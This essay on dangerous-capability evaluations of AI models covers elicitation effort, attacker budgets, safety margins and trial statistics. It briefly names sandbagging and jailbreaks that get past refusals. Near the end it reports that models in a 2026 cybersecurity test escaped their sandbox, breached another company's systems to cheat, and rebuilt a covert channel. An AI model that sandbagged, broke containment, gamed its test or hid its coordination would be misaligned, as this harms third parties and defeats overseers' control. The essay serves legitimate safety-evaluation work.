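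These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. The researchers judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring was subjective. They acknowledge that the comparison with aviation is severe for an industry with so little experience of managing these risks.

California's SB 53 may discourage companies from making the precise commitments that would make a rating easier to trust. The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The state could check whether a company kept a promise to use a helpful-only model, fine-tuning and 50 million tokens per attempt, but it would find it much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" elicitation.

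## How much elicitation a decision needs

Checking a company's promise of "appropriate" elicitation requires knowing which decision the test is for. Ranking two models takes much less elicitation than showing that neither could help an attacker, so a score good enough for a ranking may be useless for ruling out danger.

### Four uses of a score

| Question | What a static score can settle | What the evaluator has to add |
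|---|---|---|
| Which of two models is more capable? | Which one does better on these items | Equal elicitation effort for both, and separate tests of any new kind of ability |
| Does this model need more testing? | Yes, if it scores above a cautious level | Better prompts and a larger budget, so that a bad setup doesn't end the inquiry |
| Does the model have the capability? | Yes, if the capability is knowledge and the items haven't leaked | For practical abilities, a task with a result that someone can check |
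| Does the model lack the capability? | Only if it fails at something every dangerous model could do | Elicitation at least as good as the attackers', interactive tests, repeated attempts and a safety margin |

Static scores are often sufficient for comparing a model with one already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes how the leading AI developers in the Forum assess their own models, calls this a "relative capability assessment". The EU Code's exemption uses the same kind of comparison. It takes a few days, and the Forum considers it usually enough for models well behind the best ones. It is less reliable near a capability threshold, because a small rise in a benchmark score could correspond to a meaningful step towards the threshold. A new skill such as operating a computer may also need its own tests, even if the model scores lower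 on benchmarks than its predecessor.

When a score only decides whether to test further, the evaluator can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose the next test costs $100,000 and would prevent an expected $50 million of harm if the model is dangerous. The test is worth running if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.2%. METR follows this logic in its template for developers whose models are behind the frontier. The template sets benchmark thresholds deliberately low because simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities. The Forum adds that an unexpectedly low score can also justify further testing, since it may come from a faulty setup or sandbagging.

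An evaluator who wants to show that a model has a capability can stop eliciting once the model succeeds and someone has reproduced the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a procedure would wrongly report a success 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100, so odds of 1 to 10 become 10 to 1.

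For claims that a capability is absent, the Forum describes two more demanding methods. In a "bottleneck assessment", experts identify an ability that most attackers lack, such as laboratory skill, and evaluators test whether the model can supply it. If novices with the model remain well below expert level, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck remains. That conclusion assumes that the experts chose the right bottleneck and that people below expert level can't do unacceptable harm. In a "threat simulation assessment", people or models attempt a large part of a safe imitation of the attack, so the result doesn't depend on a particular bottleneck. The Forum considers this the most direct measure of risk, but too expensive to repeat for every model, and warns that a negative result may only reflect a small sample or the design of the experiment.

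The Forum's report describes its members' practices, so it is better evidence of what developers do than of whether they do enough. It also gives no detailed guidance on how capable a model must be before it needs more safeguards.

### Matching the attacker

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and the point at which an attack becomes feasible to a gate. A state laboratory already has most of the resources it needs, while a novice has few, so the same model can make an attack feasible for the laboratory and leave the novice far short. An evaluator therefore has to decide which attacker's resources to consider before choosing how much elicitation to do.

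The attacker's skill determines which techniques the evaluator should try. A novice can use ordinary prompts, long conversations and published jailbreaks, and a criminal group with programmers can also build custom scaffolds. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, because even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. Attackers can also combine models, for example by using one to plan and another to write code, and tests of a single model may miss this.

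An attacker's budget limits the number of attempts they can make. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $500 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 2% success rate looks harmless. The measure is most useful where attackers can retry without consequences, and less useful where the first failure alerts the defenders.

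METR's (2024) example protocol for testing how well models can act on their own sets the inference budget for each task at no less than twice the cost of human labour. For a task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, the budget would be at least $1,600. UK AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost less than $60 each, so at the same wage they would fall short of METR's rule on any task that takes an expert more than about 18 minutes. METR's rule may be too generous for a novice, but the comparison shows that even UK AISI's large budgets were small compared with what a well-funded attacker could spend.

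Attackers can also keep working long after the test is over, and those with the weights can fine-tune the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests testing with "bounding adversaries", people or models at least as dangerous as those who will have access after release. A company can hire security experts who are more skilled than most criminals. A bounding adversary for an open-weight model is much harder to find because, as Redwood Research points out, the developer would have to outdo the whole machine learning research community.

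### Safety margins

Testers who match today's attackers still have to allow for better tools and scaffolds later. METR's 2024 protocol does this by adjusting the measured score before comparing it with a threshold. The adjustment depends on the decision. A developer that plans to train a larger version has to allow for the extra computation, and one that plans to publish the weights has to allow for other people's fine-tuning.

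To estimate how large the adjustment should be, METR ran agents on 195 fairly easy tasks in areas such as programming, system administration and research. With a basic scaffold, the original GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI's later training and 30% of the time after it. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%. The results suggest that a developer needs a large margin if it tests a model before training it to follow instructions, and a smaller one if it tests the finished model.

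The last gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. Each success rate had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. If a developer's threshold is 60%, subtracting the best estimate of 8 points would give a limit of 52%, but a cautious developer would subtract 16 points and use 44%.

METR thought its estimate might also be too low because its team didn't have full access to the weights and left out several obvious techniques. Another reason not to reuse the number now is that the GPT-4 agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas the models that UK AISI tested on hacking tasks were still improving between 10 million and 50 million. A company in 2026 would have to repeat METR's method with its own model and the relevant tasks.

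METR also offered a conservative limit that didn't depend on a precise margin. If a model's score on the 2024 protocol corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour, METR thought it unlikely that releasing the model, or training a version with up to four times as much computation, would create a substantial risk of catastrophe. The best models are now well past an hour by METR's later measure of task length, which it calculates differently, so this limit is mainly useful for weaker models.

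An open-weight release needs a larger margin below the threshold because the margin has to last longer. Suppose better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods add 4 points to a model's score every six months, and the threshold is 60%. A company that keeps the model on its own servers and retests it every six months needs a score below 56%. If it publishes the weights and expects people to use them for three years, it needs a score below 36%. Real improvements won't be this regular, and the company can't withdraw the model if its forecast turns out to be wrong.

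Redwood Research suggests forecasting these improvements and monitoring them after release by repeating the elicitation under current conditions. For an open-weight model, monitoring can show that the forecast was wrong and give defenders some warning, but it can't restore the margin. It is therefore a poor reason to accept a smaller margin at release.

### Twenty failures

Suppose a company wants to offer a model through its own website and needs to know whether criminals could use it to break into a certain kind of server. The model scores 35% on a static set of hacking questions, below the company's screening level of 60%. The company tests it further anyway, with a practice server, a plain scaffold and 2 million tokens per attempt. The model fails all 20 attempts, and the company concludes in a draft report that the model can't break into such servers.

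If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The 13.9% figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For zero successes in *n* attempts, *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the formula 1 − *α*^(1/*n*), where *α* is the accepted chance of error. If the true rate were 13.9%, a criminal who made ten attempts would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once.

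More failures would lower the bound. It takes 59 failures to bring it below 5%, 299 to bring it below 1% and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. The bound is higher if the company needs to be confident about several capabilities at once. If it tested five kinds of attack, with 20 failures on each, and wanted 95% confidence in all five conclusions together, it could allow only a 1% chance of error for each, and the bound for each would rise to 20.6%.

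*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, develops corrections of this kind and a sequential test, which lets evaluators stop once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, the test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average. The paper also applies these methods to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

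The low score on the written questions adds little support to the draft report. In Meta's comparison, the model with the lowest score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions solved more practical challenges than the model with the highest score. The 13.9% also applies only to this model with this scaffold, token limit and server.

A better setup could matter a lot, as UK AISI illustrates with a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. With 2 million tokens, such a model would fail all 20 of the company's attempts 36% of the time. With 50 million, it would fail nine attempts in a row only 4% of the time. Nine attempts with the larger budget would therefore be much more likely to reveal its ability than the 20 the company made.

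Kaur makes the same point more generally. The evidence from a failed attempt depends on how much more often a dangerous model would succeed than a safe one. If a dangerous model would succeed 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. An evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to get as much evidence from a fixed benchmark that has to distinguish a 0.1% rate of harmful output from a 0.05% rate. If both models would succeed 90% of the time, a failure provides no evidence about which one the evaluator is testing.

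The company should start by reading the 20 transcripts. If the model spent most of its attempts waiting for permission to continue, for example, the 20 failures provide almost no evidence about its hacking ability. The next test should use a helpful-only version, the best published scaffold and 50 million tokens per attempt. The evaluators should also run a model known to be able to do the task, because if that model fails too, the setup is probably broken. At UK AISI's average price, 59 attempts would cost about $590.

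If the model breaks in and can do it again, the company has to treat the capability as present and add safeguards before release. If it fails all 59 times, the company can claim that the success rate on this server is below 5% with the stronger setup. Even this may not be low enough, because at 5% and $10 per attempt, a break-in would cost $200 on average. The claim is therefore reassuring only if failed attempts are likely to alert the defenders. If the company planned to publish the weights, it would also have to test a version fine-tuned for hacking.

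Nobody is likely to run 100,000 attempts on each task, but attackers and ordinary users together may make far more requests than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each query will produce a harmful behaviour, then measures how the highest of these probabilities rise as more queries are sampled. It uses that trend to forecast behaviours for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The method could help the company estimate risks from heavy use, but a forecast based on queries to a plain chat model might not hold for the same model with a better scaffold.

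### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator can do this kind of testing only if the developer allows it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels, which cover the model itself, information about it and the time available:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
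|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, safety filters switched on or off | Mostly minimal, such as the system prompt and assurances about internal results | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, control of sampling and the probabilities of output tokens | Also the company's evaluation methods in detail | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also internal activations, gradients and custom training objectives | Also full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

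Besides helpful-only versions and fine-tuning, evaluators can use reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They can check the traces to see whether the model lacked the right idea or had it and withheld it. Token probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples, which is useful when evaluators have only a few days.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for release decisions that depend on the evaluation. The choice should also depend on the attacker. AL1 may be enough to test what a novice could get from a hosted chat model, but it can't rule out that a group with the weights could obtain a capability, because that group could fine-tune the model and AL1 doesn't allow fine-tuning.

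In practice, evaluators have often had much less than this. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no public record of a company giving outside evaluators more than 20 working days, or of an outside evaluation of a closed model with AL3 access. They think the leading companies could clearly provide AL2 access already.

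Wider access has risks for the developer. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model or leak a list of the model's weaknesses, and token probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary, monitored accounts. That seems reasonable for AL2, but for AL3 this approach depends partly on privacy tools that are still slow and awkward to use on large models.

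When a developer can't share something, it should at least say what the evaluators couldn't check. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but a reader can't learn from it how OpenAI tested the model or how closely the results agreed.

### Writing the plan down first

Even after fixing the setup, the company with 20 failures could mislead readers by stopping the tests when the result looked good, dismissing an inconvenient success as cheating, or choosing the 5% limit after seeing the data. Registering the plan in advance lets readers see such changes.

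*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before the main data collection, the evaluators register their plan in a time-stamped archive. They can keep the plan confidential, which matters when it describes weapons-related tests. At the end of the evaluation, they publish or privately file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

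For the server test, the plan would state the attacker, the acceptable success rate, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping. It would also define success and how the company will count refusals, crashes and cheating. METR's protocol has a suitable stopping rule. If a safety claim requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, evaluators repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it, correcting for the option to stop early. If they can't achieve this, they treat the model as above the threshold.

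The company can register how much time and money it will spend on tuning, which techniques it will try and which tasks it will leave untouched until the end. It can't register the final prompt, which it hasn't found yet, but the final report can give the settings it actually used.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that registration may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover flaws in their design only once testing begins. This is a good argument against a binding plan, but Carro and colleagues allow changes if evaluators document them. A more serious limitation is the lack of evidence that their protocol improves AI evaluations. They illustrate it with five existing studies and one hypothetical one, and their claim that registration reduces selective reporting is based largely on experience in medicine and psychology.

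### The case against heavy elicitation

Thorough elicitation is expensive. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and describes its elicitation guidelines as labour-intensive even at that scale. A small developer might spend more on testing than on training. It is therefore reasonable not to require thorough elicitation for every comparison or quick check, but a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability still requires it. A developer that can't afford thorough elicitation can make a narrower claim, or apply safeguards as though the model had the capability.

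Testing also takes time. Meanwhile, competitors may release their own models, and the model under test may change so much that the results no longer apply. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies can sometimes release a model to trusted partners or with strict usage limits, and add precautionary safeguards while testing continues. This works when the company can change or withdraw access quickly, but not for open weights or for a capability that is dangerous inside the company before any release.

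Strong elicitation can raise false alarms too. With months of work, expert fine-tuning and a huge budget, testers may elicit an ability that no likely attacker could. The company might then restrict a model that biologists need for vaccine research. Reporting results at several levels of elicitation effort would make this less likely. If the model fails with every method a novice could use and succeeds only after expert fine-tuning, the company can protect the weights without refusing ordinary biology questions. Under METR's protocol, an alarm from the cautious thresholds is mainly a reason to pause and run better tests before paying for expensive safeguards.

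Tailored setups also make scores harder to compare, but running a shared baseline as well usually costs little compared with the elicitation.

The most serious objection is that the testing itself can cause harm. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. The models then compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. One timeline suggests that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, when models in training coordinated exploits through shared infrastructure. The company fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel.

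Removing refusals, adding tools and allowing longer runs all make a model more likely to break out of its test environment. It makes more sense to treat isolation as part of elicitation, and to delay the strongest tests until the containment is good enough, than to elicit less. A company that elicits less might release the same model without knowing what it can do. If a model does break out, the company should stop the test, because it no longer needs more attempts to find out whether the model has dangerous hacking abilities.
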